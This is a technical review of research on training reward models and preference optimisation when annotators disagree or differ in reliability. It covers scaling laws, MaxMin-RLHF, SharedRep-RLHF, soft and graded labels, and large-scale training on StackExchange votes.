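To learn from only the additive number of examples, the learner must know every example's group and be able to request more examples from a chosen group. Annotation projects often collect data in a few large batches, which leaves little opportunity to adjust which groups they sample. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies how limiting the number of sampling rounds affects the number of examples needed.

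Some methods need far more comparisons than training K separate models. One is the consistent loss of Shirali and colleagues, which uses only comparisons on which all K groups agree. If the groups chose independently and at random, they would all agree on one comparison in 512 for K = 10, and on one in about 560 trillion for K = 50.

### A scaling law for DPO with many values

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derive a law for ordinary DPO in which K is the number of values in the training data. Their main example is a dataset of personas from the AI company Anthropic. For the persona "risk-averse", for instance, a prompt might ask the model whether it would make a particular statement about investments. Training rewards the model for reacting positively to cautious statements and negatively to statements in favour of large risks.

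A language model represents each prompt as a list of numbers, its embedding. Im and Li assume that the embeddings for each value form two clusters, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that oppose it. Apart from a component that all embeddings share, the centres of the two clusters are mirror images. The main theorem also assumes that

- each value has its own direction, at right angles to the directions of all the others;
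- the embeddings lie very close to the centres of their clusters;
- each cluster has one preferred and one rejected response, and no two values have the same pair of responses;
- each cluster supplies Q training examples, so the whole dataset contains 2KQ;
- training changes only the last layer and stops after a limited number of steps.

The model makes an error on a new prompt if training has not raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Under these assumptions, with high probability when Q is large enough,

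share of errors ≤ 2K × Q² × e^(−Q/45)

The exponential eventually outweighs everything else, so Q needs to grow only logarithmically with K. The table shows the values of Q at which the right-hand side equals 5%.

| Number of values K | Examples per cluster Q | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 763 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 994 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

Going from one value to 1,000 raises the requirement per cluster by 45%, but raises the total almost 1,500-fold. (Im and Li quote 875 samples per value for K = 10. Since Q counts one cluster and each value has two, this is really about 1,750 per value.)

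The total grows this quickly because learning one value hardly helps the model learn the others. In Im and Li's equations, one training example influences another only if their responses share tokens and their embeddings point in related directions. Examples about risk therefore help the model learn little about agreeableness. The logarithm comes from requiring success on all K values at once, which means the probability of failure on each must be smaller. The training time in the theorem also grows in proportion to K, because each value contributes only 1/K of the average gradient.

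Im and Li write that the number of samples per value must grow logarithmically, but their theorem shows only that this growth is enough under its assumptions. The theorem bounds the error from above, so it doesn't rule out that a developer could manage with fewer samples.

The numbers in the table are less reliable than the logarithmic growth. The main text's formula for the probability that the bound holds is so loose that, for ten values, it gives no guarantee until Q exceeds about 160,000. A tighter version in the appendix can work with much less data and preserves the logarithmic growth, but contains an unspecified constant.

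Real embeddings are also much more spread out than the theorem allows. Its conditions limit the average squared distance from a cluster's centre to about 0.005. Im and Li measured 0.227 on the persona data, after scaling the embeddings to an average length of 1. This is over 40 times the limit, though they describe the variance as relatively small. They did find that embeddings for different personas were close to perpendicular after subtracting the shared component.

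Their experiments fully fine-tuned several language models on different numbers of personas. These are the error rates on held-out statements for two of the models:

| Number of personas | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

The errors rise with the number of personas, as the theory predicts when the amount of data per value stays the same. These experiments did not test the logarithmic law itself, which would require increasing the data per persona along with K and checking that the error stays constant. The four settings also have no personas in common, so part of the increase may reflect harder personas. The single persona was a belief in rule utilitarianism, while the set of eight included political conservatism and a desire to be more creative.

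The values in the theorem do not conflict. The model can tell from the prompt which value applies, so one model can learn them all without a floor, as with news and code. The theorem does not cover the case where two people react differently to the same statement about investments, so it gives the number of comparisons needed to learn many topics, not the number needed to satisfy people who disagree.

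### Learning what the worst-off group wants

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 for groups of people whose preferences differ. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the assistant to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparing rewards across groups requires a common zero point, which cannot be inferred from the groups' choices.

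A small group also has few labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, apply a known bound to the separate reward models. With a negligible penalty on large weights, the error in a group's weights is at most proportional to

(1/γ) × √(d/N_u)

where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. If 5% of the comparisons come from the minority and 95% from the majority, the minority's bound is about 4.4 times as large. More data shrinks both bounds, but the ratio remains. The bound also controls the error only for the kinds of difference between responses that the group's own comparisons contain.

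The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the model allows. It is 0.105 when the maximum reward is 2 and 0.018 when it is 4. The number of comparisons needed for a given bound is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling the maximum reward from 2 to 4 raises that number 35-fold.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a film-review experiment from the MaxMin-RLHF work, in which the majority preferred positive text and the minority preferred concise text. As the minority's share of the data shrank, its scores fell significantly below those achieved by an assistant trained with the true rewards. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

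Their alternative assumes that the groups' preferences are combinations of a few shared traits. Each trait has its own d weights, and a group's reward is a weighted average of the trait rewards. One group may care mostly about accuracy and another mostly about brevity, but comparisons from either group help the model learn the weights for both traits. If the groups share no traits, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

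Counting weights gives a rough idea of the saving. With d = 1,000, 50 groups and five traits, separate models have 50,000 weights in total. The shared model has 5 × 1,000 for the traits and 5 × 50 for the groups, or 5,250. By the rule of thumb above, learning the shared model to within 0.05 would take about 2.1 million comparisons, instead of 20 million for the separate models. Each group still gets its own reward model, unlike in multi-distribution learning, where all groups share a single compromise.

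Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error bound for their estimates shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of each group, and show that this improves on MaxMin-RLHF. The minority still has to supply some labels, because only its own choices show how it weighs the traits. In the rough example, it would have to supply about 2,000 comparisons for the model to learn its five weights, compared with 400,000 for a model of its own. If the minority cares about a trait that matters to nobody else, the model has to learn that entire trait from the minority's comparisons, and most of this reduction disappears.

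Protecting the worst-off group takes more data than ordinary RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the group with the lowest reward is also the one whose ideal response distribution has the highest entropy (spread). They bound the number of extra samples by a constant times 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap in this entropy between groups. Nearly tied groups therefore take many samples to tell apart, and halving the gap multiplies the bound by 16.

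In experiments on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, the shared method beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate. The advantage was clearest when the minority was small.

### Inferring a new person's preferences from examples

A developer may not know in advance which groups will use an assistant. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer to infer a person's reward function from a set of that person's comparisons. The comparisons are part of the model's input, so the model can adapt to a new person without retraining. The method allows for infinitely many kinds of people, so it doesn't need a fixed number of groups, K.

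Sun and colleagues' theoretical model is a transformer with a single simplified attention layer. It multiplies each of a new person's choices by the feature difference between the two responses, averages the results, and applies fixed weights learned from earlier people. They prove that the model's predictions can remain wrong for some people even with unlimited examples.

A case with one feature shows why. Suppose that exactly one response in each pair has the feature, and that a person's reward for it is θ. Count a choice of the response with the feature as +1 and a choice of the other as −1. Someone with θ = 1 chooses the feature 73% of the time, for an average of 0.46. Someone with θ = 4 chooses it 98% of the time, for an average of 0.96. To recover θ, the model would have to multiply the first average by 2.2 and the second by 4.1, but it has only one multiplier. If it multiplies both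 by 3, it predicts that they choose the feature 80% and 95% of the time. It still identifies the response each person prefers, but with many features the distortion can differ between features and lead to wrong rankings too.

Sun and colleagues' theorem establishes only that a one-layer transformer cannot adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone, though they conclude that this is impossible even for expressive transformers. If a person's comparisons cover all the features, ordinary logistic regression recovers θ as the number of comparisons grows, so the obstacle is the one-layer model rather than the binary choices. The theorem does not rule out the deeper transformers that other researchers have constructed, which carry out gradient descent on the examples in their input.

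Like Echenique and colleagues, they address this by adding response times. They prove that this removes the bias in their model, and report better adaptation on synthetic data and real human decisions. The impossibility theorem describes the limit of many examples, so it does not show how few are enough for a useful reward model.

### Different wants or different reliability?

So far the groups have wanted different things. Annotators may also want the same thing but judge with different reliability, because some are experts and others are tired or careless. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume a single reward function for everyone and give each annotator a scale s:

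P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (r(A) − r(B))))

At s = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. At s = 0, the annotator picks either response with equal probability, and when s is negative, the annotator tends to pick the worse one. The scale s depends on recorded characteristics of the annotator, such as age, and the method learns this dependence together with the reward.

Unreliable annotators cannot reverse the pooled preference between two responses as long as every scale is positive. Suppose that A is better than B by 2, that 60% of annotators have a scale of 1 and that the rest have a scale of 0.1. A then wins 75% of comparisons, and a pooled fit scores it 1.1 higher than B, which understates the true gap of 2 but still ranks A first.

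Unreliable annotators are also less informative. For two responses of similar reward, the information in a choice is proportional to s², so an annotator with a scale of 0.5 has to label four times as many pairs as one with a scale of 1 to provide the same information. If half the annotators are of each kind and the developer knows which are which, the developer needs 1.6 times as many comparisons as with only reliable annotators. This changes the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent, and it does not create a floor.

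Liu, Lu and Sun analyze an assistant that generates several responses and uses the reward model to pick the one whose reward has the highest lower confidence limit. This guards against responses that score well only because of estimation error. They prove that the expected gap between this policy and the best possible one falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much data, as halving ε does in the formulas above.

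The result assumes that the numbers of weights for the reward and the scale stay fixed. Fitting both together is a nonconvex problem, so an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution. The convergence guarantee applies only if the algorithm starts close enough to the true values.

A single pair of responses cannot show which kind of difference is present. In the earlier 60/40 example, where the minority prefers B by 4, the choices would be the same if everyone preferred A by 2 but the minority had a scale of −2. A would then be better for everyone, including the minority. If the developer knows who belongs to the minority, several pairs can help, because one scale has to fit all of an annotator's choices. An annotator who reverses the majority's preference about tone but shares its preference about accuracy does not fit the single-reward model.

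### Which results need group labels

| Result | What the developer must know | How the number of comparisons grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-distribution learning | The group behind each example, with the option to request more from any group | As d + K |
| DPO law of Im and Li | Nothing about annotators, because the prompt identifies the value | As K log K in total |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each annotator's group | As K × d for groups of equal size |
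| SharedRep-RLHF | Each annotator's group | As (d + K) × the number of traits, by counting weights |
| Consistent DPO-style loss of Shirali and colleagues | A choice from every group on every pair | Exponentially if the groups choose independently |
| In-context adaptation | Which comparisons came from the same person | No fixed K |
| Single reward with varying reliability | Characteristics that predict an annotator's reliability | No K, because everyone has the same reward |

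If nobody has recorded the groups, the kind of feedback determines whether a developer can discover them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) shows that a limited number of binary comparisons per person cannot identify the hidden preferences, even with infinitely many people. Rankings of three or more responses are enough, even if the rankings are incomplete.

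For example, suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, everyone is indifferent among the three. If each person compares only one pair, every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. If each person ranks all three responses, the first population produces only two orders and the second produces all six.

The same paper adapts DPO to look for hidden groups of annotators. The method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, trains a model for each group with those probabilities as weights, and repeats the two steps. Some annotators may still end up in the wrong group, and their labels can bring back a floor, as in regression with two rules.

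## Experiments that train reward models on mixed or noisy preferences

Most reward models are language models fine-tuned on a limited number of comparisons, so neither ridge regression nor theory that assumes unlimited data describes them exactly. Only experiments can show how much conflicting labels slow their learning. Such experiments need a baseline, which is the scaling curve for the same kind of model trained on labels from a single source.

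### One labeller and up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this baseline in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, learned from the large model's choices. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts, which made 300 pairs to compare per prompt and 300,000 in total.

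To test a proxy, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection. A language model writes n responses to a new prompt, the proxy picks the one it scores highest, and the 70B model scores that pick. The gain is how far the pick's score lies above the average response, in standard deviations. As n grows, the gain rises at first but can later fall, because the proxy increasingly picks responses that it overrates. Aouad and colleagues took the highest gain for any n up to 8,192 and found that

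peak gain ≈ a + b × √(ln N)

where N is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. Unlike a loss, this quantity rises with more data.

The formula comes from a simple model in which the rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. N comparisons involve at most 2N responses, and only a share p of those suit any given prompt. The best of m normal draws lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the gain can't exceed roughly √(2 ln(2pN)). A developer can get close to this limit by comparing every pair among √(2N) responses, which takes N comparisons and reveals their ranking. The gain is then about √(2 ln(p√(2N))), which is smaller than the limit by a factor of √2 when N is large.

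The theory also covers the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting model. If the divergence between the two, which measures how much their response probabilities differ, is at most D, the gain is at most √(2D). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting D grow in proportion to ln N. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one lets the assistant exploit the proxy's errors.

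The gain grows so slowly that, by the fitted formula, a developer who has gone from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would need about 1.2 billion to achieve the same improvement again. If the gain grew with ln N rather than √(ln N), 150 million would be enough. The results for the 0.6B proxy can't distinguish the two, since √(ln N) explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and ln N explains 99.0%. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies, √(ln N) fits better by a small but statistically significant margin. Growth proportional to √N or N fits much worse in every case.

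All four of these functions grow without limit. Aouad and colleagues did not test a curve that approaches a ceiling as a power of N, the counterpart of the usual scaling law with a floor. Adding data in their experiments also increased both the number of prompts and the number of training steps, because they enlarged the training set by adding prompts and trained each proxy on its data once, in steps of 600 comparisons. The smallest training set contained two prompts and allowed one training step, while the largest allowed 500 steps.

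In a second set of runs, the 70B model chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the response it scored higher, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The √(ln N) curve still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, although ln N fitted the 0.6B proxy marginally better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. They did not run the 4B proxy with noise.

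In regression, random errors lower the scaling exponent from ν to ν/(1+ν). A similar effect would be hard to detect here from the fit of a √(ln N) curve. Suppose that N noisy comparisons are only as useful as N^c clean ones, with c below 1. Since √(ln N^c) equals √c × √(ln N), the curve keeps its form, with a smaller b. The good fits show that the gain grows slowly with or without noise, but they don't show how many clean comparisons would match N noisy ones as N grows.

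### Five preference datasets in one reward model

In an earlier study, *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on each of five public datasets and another on all five pooled. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless sets, the OASST1 set of assistant conversations, WebGPT's answers to questions, and a set of summaries. They drew 40,000 training comparisons from each, repeating examples where a set was too small. The table shows the pooled model's accuracy minus that of the separate model, in percentage points.

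| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

(The last column averages the five differences. Some of the averages that Zeng and colleagues report don't match their own results for the individual datasets. They give 71.5% for separate training at 13B, where the five accuracies average 70.9%.)

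Pooling clearly hurt the smallest model. The 7B model did better with pooling on three of the five datasets, but only the gain on WebGPT is larger than chance could produce with 1,000 to 2,000 test pairs. WebGPT was the smallest dataset, with about 17,000 distinct comparisons, so adding data from the others could help most there. Across the other four datasets, pooling lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points at 7B and by 1.1 points at 13B.

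Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with diverse preferences. But the step from 2.8B to 7B is also a change from Pythia to Llama 2, which differ in much more than size. Each pooled model also trained on five times as many examples as a separate one, so longer training may explain some of its successes.

The experiment is also a weak test of conflicting labelling rules. A request to summarise a post looks very different from a question for WebGPT, so a large enough model can usually identify from the prompt which dataset's standard applies. Zeng and colleagues do report some evidence of conflict, since the averaged scores of the five separate models were correct only 53% to 58% of the time. But those models may also have scored responses on different scales, which would let the model with the largest scores dominate the average.

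Pooling had a more consistent effect on calibration, making it worse at every model size. A reward model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from its scores. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.10. Pooling raised the error from 0.033 to 0.057 at 7B and from 0.028 to 0.056 at 13B.

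A pooled model can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated on each dataset. If it is 70% confident everywhere, but right 75% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another of the same size, its calibration error is zero overall and 0.05 on each dataset. More data of the same kind would not correct this unless the model learned to tell the two datasets apart.

### Reweighting the datasets

Zeng and colleagues propose MORE (multi-objective reward learning), a training method meant to find what the datasets have in common. Every training batch contains examples from all five datasets. For each dataset, the method calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the model's parameters change. It uses only the last layer's parameters for this step to save computation. It then chooses non-negative dataset weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted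 sum of the gradients as short as possible. Finally, it trains the whole model on the sum of the dataset losses, using the same weights.

Suppose two datasets have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −1), which agree on the first coordinate and have opposite signs on the second. Equal weights give (1, 1), so the second coordinate takes the sign of the first dataset's gradient, which is larger. MORE would choose weights of 1/4 and 3/4, which give (1, 0), so the conflicting coordinates cancel and the model learns only what both datasets support.

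On the Helpful and Harmless test sets, the 7B model was about as accurate with MORE (72.3%) as with ordinary pooling (72.4%), but MORE lowered its calibration error from 0.028 to 0.014. Across all five datasets, the reduction was smaller, from 0.057 to 0.046, and separate training had the lowest error, at 0.033. At 13B, MORE reduced the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.050, but average accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

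Zeng and colleagues' own measurements offer little support for their view that poor calibration comes from "over-rewarding", the tendency of reward models to give extreme scores. For the 1.4B model on the Helpful set, unusually large score differences averaged 0.87 with separate training, 0.63 with pooling and 0.60 with MORE. The separately trained model had the most extreme scores but about the same calibration error as the pooled one. MORE's scores were almost as extreme as the pooled model's, but its calibration error was two-thirds lower.

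Another experiment tested whether better calibration leads to a better assistant. The Alpaca model wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model chose the best, and Alpaca then trained on the chosen responses. GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained with the 7B MORE model in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the pooled model in 32%, with the rest tied. Calibration can't have caused the difference, because choosing the best of four responses depends only on their order. Halving every score, for example, would change a model's calibration but not its choices. MORE probably also improved the ranking of Alpaca's responses, though accuracy on the test sets did not show it.

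In their 2024 abstract, Zeng and colleagues call their work the first quantitative analysis of a scaling law for reward models trained on diverse preferences, and say the effect of diversity depends on model size and data size. Their experiments do not establish a data scaling law, because they fit no exponent and kept every dataset at about 40,000 comparisons. The amount of data changes only when the number of datasets increases from two to five, which also changes the mixture. MORE's calibration on the Helpful and Harmless sets improved as datasets were added, but this could be due to the greater variety or to the larger amount of data.

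### Labels with more than two levels

MORE changes the weight of each dataset but keeps the usual labels, which record only which response won. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) study labels that also record how clearly that response won. They note that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 graded their preferences on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then merged the top two levels and discarded the rest when training its reward model.

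In their method, a label Z is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the share of people who prefer response A to response B. A tie is 0.5. The loss is

−Z × ln P(A preferred) − (1 − Z) × ln P(B preferred)

which is the ordinary reward-model loss when Z is 0 or 1. The loss is linear in Z, so with unlimited data it depends only on Z's average for each pair. If graded labels have the same average as binary ones, the reward model converges to the same scores. Grading therefore can't correct the errors that pooling causes. In the earlier 60/40 example, the average label is 0.536 either way, and the fitted model still ranks A first.

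Finer grades reduce the noise in a finite dataset. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded labels lower or leave unchanged a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. To test the effect, they simulated labels with a 27B reward model and trained two small models on them, with five runs per setting. The table's second column gives the variance of a label when 70% of people prefer A. The other columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

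| Possible labels | Variance at 70% | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.21 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.06 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 | 0.02 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought more than half of the total improvement. On held-out data from the training distribution, however, exact probabilities beat binary labels by at most about half a percentage point. The 27B model that supplied the labels ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels conveyed more information from it. The experiment shows the value of precise labels when they come from one good source and there is no disagreement between real people.

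A second experiment fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed between 0% and 75% ties, but the loss against the 27B model's probabilities changed a great deal. For Gemma, it fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. A model trained only on clear wins can keep lowering its training loss by widening its score differences, which leads to a large loss when it is confidently wrong. Ties discourage such wide differences. When all comparisons were ties, both models gave every response nearly the same score, and their loss was 0.693, the value for giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

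In practice, graded labels need a numerical meaning for each grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of stating their own. If most of them overestimate how many people share their views, their errors won't cancel out. These predictions would also contain less information about which groups disagree.

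### Votes from several annotators

If several people label the same pair, a developer can calculate a soft label directly as the share of votes for each response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels with the more common practice of keeping only the majority's choice. They used three datasets with votes from people, plus PersonalLLM, where ten reward models cast the votes. These are the results on RewardBench for a 1B Llama model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss:

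| Training data | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Loss, soft labels | Loss, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 8,000 pairs | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| HelpSteer2, 9,000 pairs | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer3, 20,000 pairs | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PersonalLLM, 40,000 pairs | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Soft labels gave a lower loss on three of the four datasets but higher accuracy on only the two larger ones, though the datasets differ in many other ways. Model size may matter too. On MultiPref, soft labels gave lower accuracy than majority labels with the 1B and 3B models but higher accuracy with the 8B model (72.6% versus 69.0%).

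Majority labels treat a narrow win like a unanimous one. Soft labels preserve the difference, but a Bradley–Terry model can express it only by bringing the two scores closer together. A divided vote then looks the same as indifference. Fang and colleagues instead give each response a mean reward r and a spread s. The probability of preferring A to B is the normal distribution function at

(r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)

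so a close vote can result from similar means or from large spreads.

Doubling every mean and every spread leaves these probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. To fix the scale and the zero point, Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response's quality exceeds the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2.

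Adding anchors from an existing reward model raised accuracy on MultiPref from 48.1% to 67.0% for the 1B model and from 78.3% to 82.9% for the 8B model. Fixing the scale and zero point can't fully explain the improvement, because neither affects how the model ranks responses. The anchors also add knowledge from outside the dataset, and the reward model that supplied them scored 93.1% on RewardBench on its own. Fang and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels, which would have shown how much the spread contributes.

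The anchor labels contain no disagreement either, since each comes from one score by one judge. Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with a tied vote, so their results don't show how well the learned spread measures conflict on the most contested pairs.

The choice of labels also mattered when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train an assistant and scored the result with a separate 13B reward model. In best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, soft and majority labels performed similarly. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores also matters, the assistant trained with majority labels soon got worse as it exploited errors in the reward model. The assistant trained with the mean-and-spread model without anchors did too, even though that model had learned from soft labels. With anchors, the assistant's performance remained stable.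 Fang and colleagues do not report a quick decline for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with soft labels.

### An experiment with two labellers

None of the studies described here varies the primary share α and the number of comparisons N together while the labellers disagree. It therefore remains untested whether a neural network follows the three stages predicted by regression with two rules (the single-rule rate, a slower decline and a plateau).

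The set-up of Aouad and colleagues could test it by adding a second large reward model that scores the same responses by a different standard. For each pair, the experimenter would choose the labeller at random, with probability α for the primary one, and hide the choice from the proxy. The experimenter would train proxies on every combination of several values of α and N. Both labellers would need prompts from the same distribution, or the proxy could learn to infer the labeller from the prompt.

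An artificial labeller is useful here because the experimenter knows its exact probability of choosing each response, and so can subtract the lowest possible loss instead of estimating it from the curve. Any floor that remains on the primary labeller's loss must then come from the mixture, the model or the training.

The amount of data the experiment needs depends on α. In the earlier regression example with α = 0.9, the plateau began at about 59 million examples. With α = 0.75 and the same correlation and exponent, the first stage would end at about 450 comparisons and the plateau would begin at about 107,000, so runs from 100 to a few million comparisons would cover all three stages. Ten times as much data should divide the loss by about 2.2 in the first stage and 1.8 in the second, and the measurements must be precise enough to distinguish the two. The formula assumes squared loss and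 ignores constant factors, and a network may have a different exponent, so the experimenter should measure the curve for α = 1 first and use it to choose the other settings.

The training settings must also be tuned for each dataset. In regression, the slower second stage appears only with the best penalty for each N, and too small a penalty produces a higher plateau. For a network, this would mean tuning the weight penalty and stopping time separately for each combination of α and N, using held-out labels from the primary labeller. A single pass through the data would give small datasets too few training steps.

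Two further conditions would help identify the cause of any slowdown. In one, coin flips would replace the second labeller's choices. Suppose the primary labeller prefers response A 88% of the time and supplies 90% of the labels. If coin flips supply the rest, A's share of wins falls to 84%. This leaves a small floor on the loss but doesn't change which response ranks first, whereas a second labeller with strong opposing preferences can reverse the ranking. The experimenter should therefore track ranking accuracy as well as loss.

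In the other condition, the proxy would receive a tag identifying the labeller. With enough data, a large enough proxy could then learn both standards, and the floor should disappear. If the loss still levels off, the limit comes from the network or its training, since the tag removes the ambiguity in the labels.

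## Large-scale preference training and annotator disagreement

The largest reward-model experiment described so far used 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by another model. Public forums supply far more, based on people's votes. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange to test whether preference learning follows a scaling law.

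### Fifteen million comparisons from forum votes

Each comparison consists of a forum question and two of its answers. The preferred answer is the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it). Wang and colleagues first trained separate 7B models on 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and kept StackExchange because the model trained on it did best on all five benchmark scores. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the full StackExchange set, in a single pass with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

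During training they measured the loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from StackExchange:

| Kind of test | Test sets | What decides the preferred response | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Three sets of responses with planted errors or off-topic content | The builders of the test made the other response worse | Fell for all three models |
| Objective | Six sets on coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions | A check against a correct answer | 1.5B: fell on none. 7B: fell slightly on two and rose on some harder ones. 72B: fell throughout |
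| Subjective | Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer2 and the helpfulness part of RMB | Visitors to a public website, trained annotators and GPT-4 respectively | Levelled off quickly or rose for all three models |

Wang and colleagues call the declines power laws, but they give no fitted exponents or floors, so the curves can't be compared with the exponents from regression. The training loss of the 72B model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, which no smooth formula would predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, but the drop occurred in only one run.

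### Why the subjective losses stayed flat

The explanation that Wang and colleagues examine most closely is style. People who compare chatbot answers often favour long ones with headings, lists and bold text, whereas the forum-trained models relied less on such features as training went on. To separate style from content, they calculated a combined score for each test pair:

R = a × (difference in reward) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in lists) + b₃ × (difference in headings) + b₄ × (difference in bold text)

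They chose the five weights that gave the lowest loss on the test set. The style terms therefore account for as much of the annotators' preference for length and formatting as possible, whether or not the reward model's scores also reflect it. For the uncontrolled version, they set the four style weights to zero and fitted only *a*.

Style control changed the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 results substantially, and more so for larger models and later in training. With it, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind. Style therefore hid much of the benefit of model size. But the loss still didn't improve with more data, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. The style explanation fits the trained annotators' labels in HelpSteer2 least well, because style control barely affected those results and their curve was still flat.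 Style control also covers only length and formatting, so it can't remove differences in tone or cultural expectations.

Overconfidence doesn't explain the flat curves either. A model that is right 65% of the time has a loss of 0.65 if its two scores always differ by 0.6. If they always differ by 2, the loss is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring both responses equally. A model could therefore rank responses better as it trains and still get a higher loss. Fitting the multiplier *a* removes this effect, because a small *a* shrinks all the differences, but the curves remained flat.

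Random errors in the test labels would shrink measured improvements but not eliminate them. If 30% of the labels were wrong at random, an increase in true accuracy from 70% to 80% would appear as an increase from 58% to 62%. The Chatbot Arena labels also clearly contain more information than the forum-trained models learned. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena choices. Another 7B model, trained on RLHFlow, a public collection of about 800,000 preference comparisons, predicted 65.5%, though the training settings differed.

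Errors in the training votes don't seem to explain the flat curves. Wang and colleagues discarded StackExchange votes that conflicted with either of two strong reward models. Training on the remaining pairs raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena only from 63.1% to 63.6%.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the discarded votes alone. These models ranked responses almost exactly backwards, with 16% to 20% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with about 85% for models trained on the retained votes. They conclude that researchers should treat the discarded votes as genuine preferences, not noise. The experiment can't establish this, because random mistakes selected this way would look the same as the preferences of a real minority. Suppose that everyone agrees on which responses are better, that 10% of votes are random slips, and that the filter removes exactly those slips. Every discarded vote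 would then point the wrong way, so a model trained on those votes would also learn to rank backwards.

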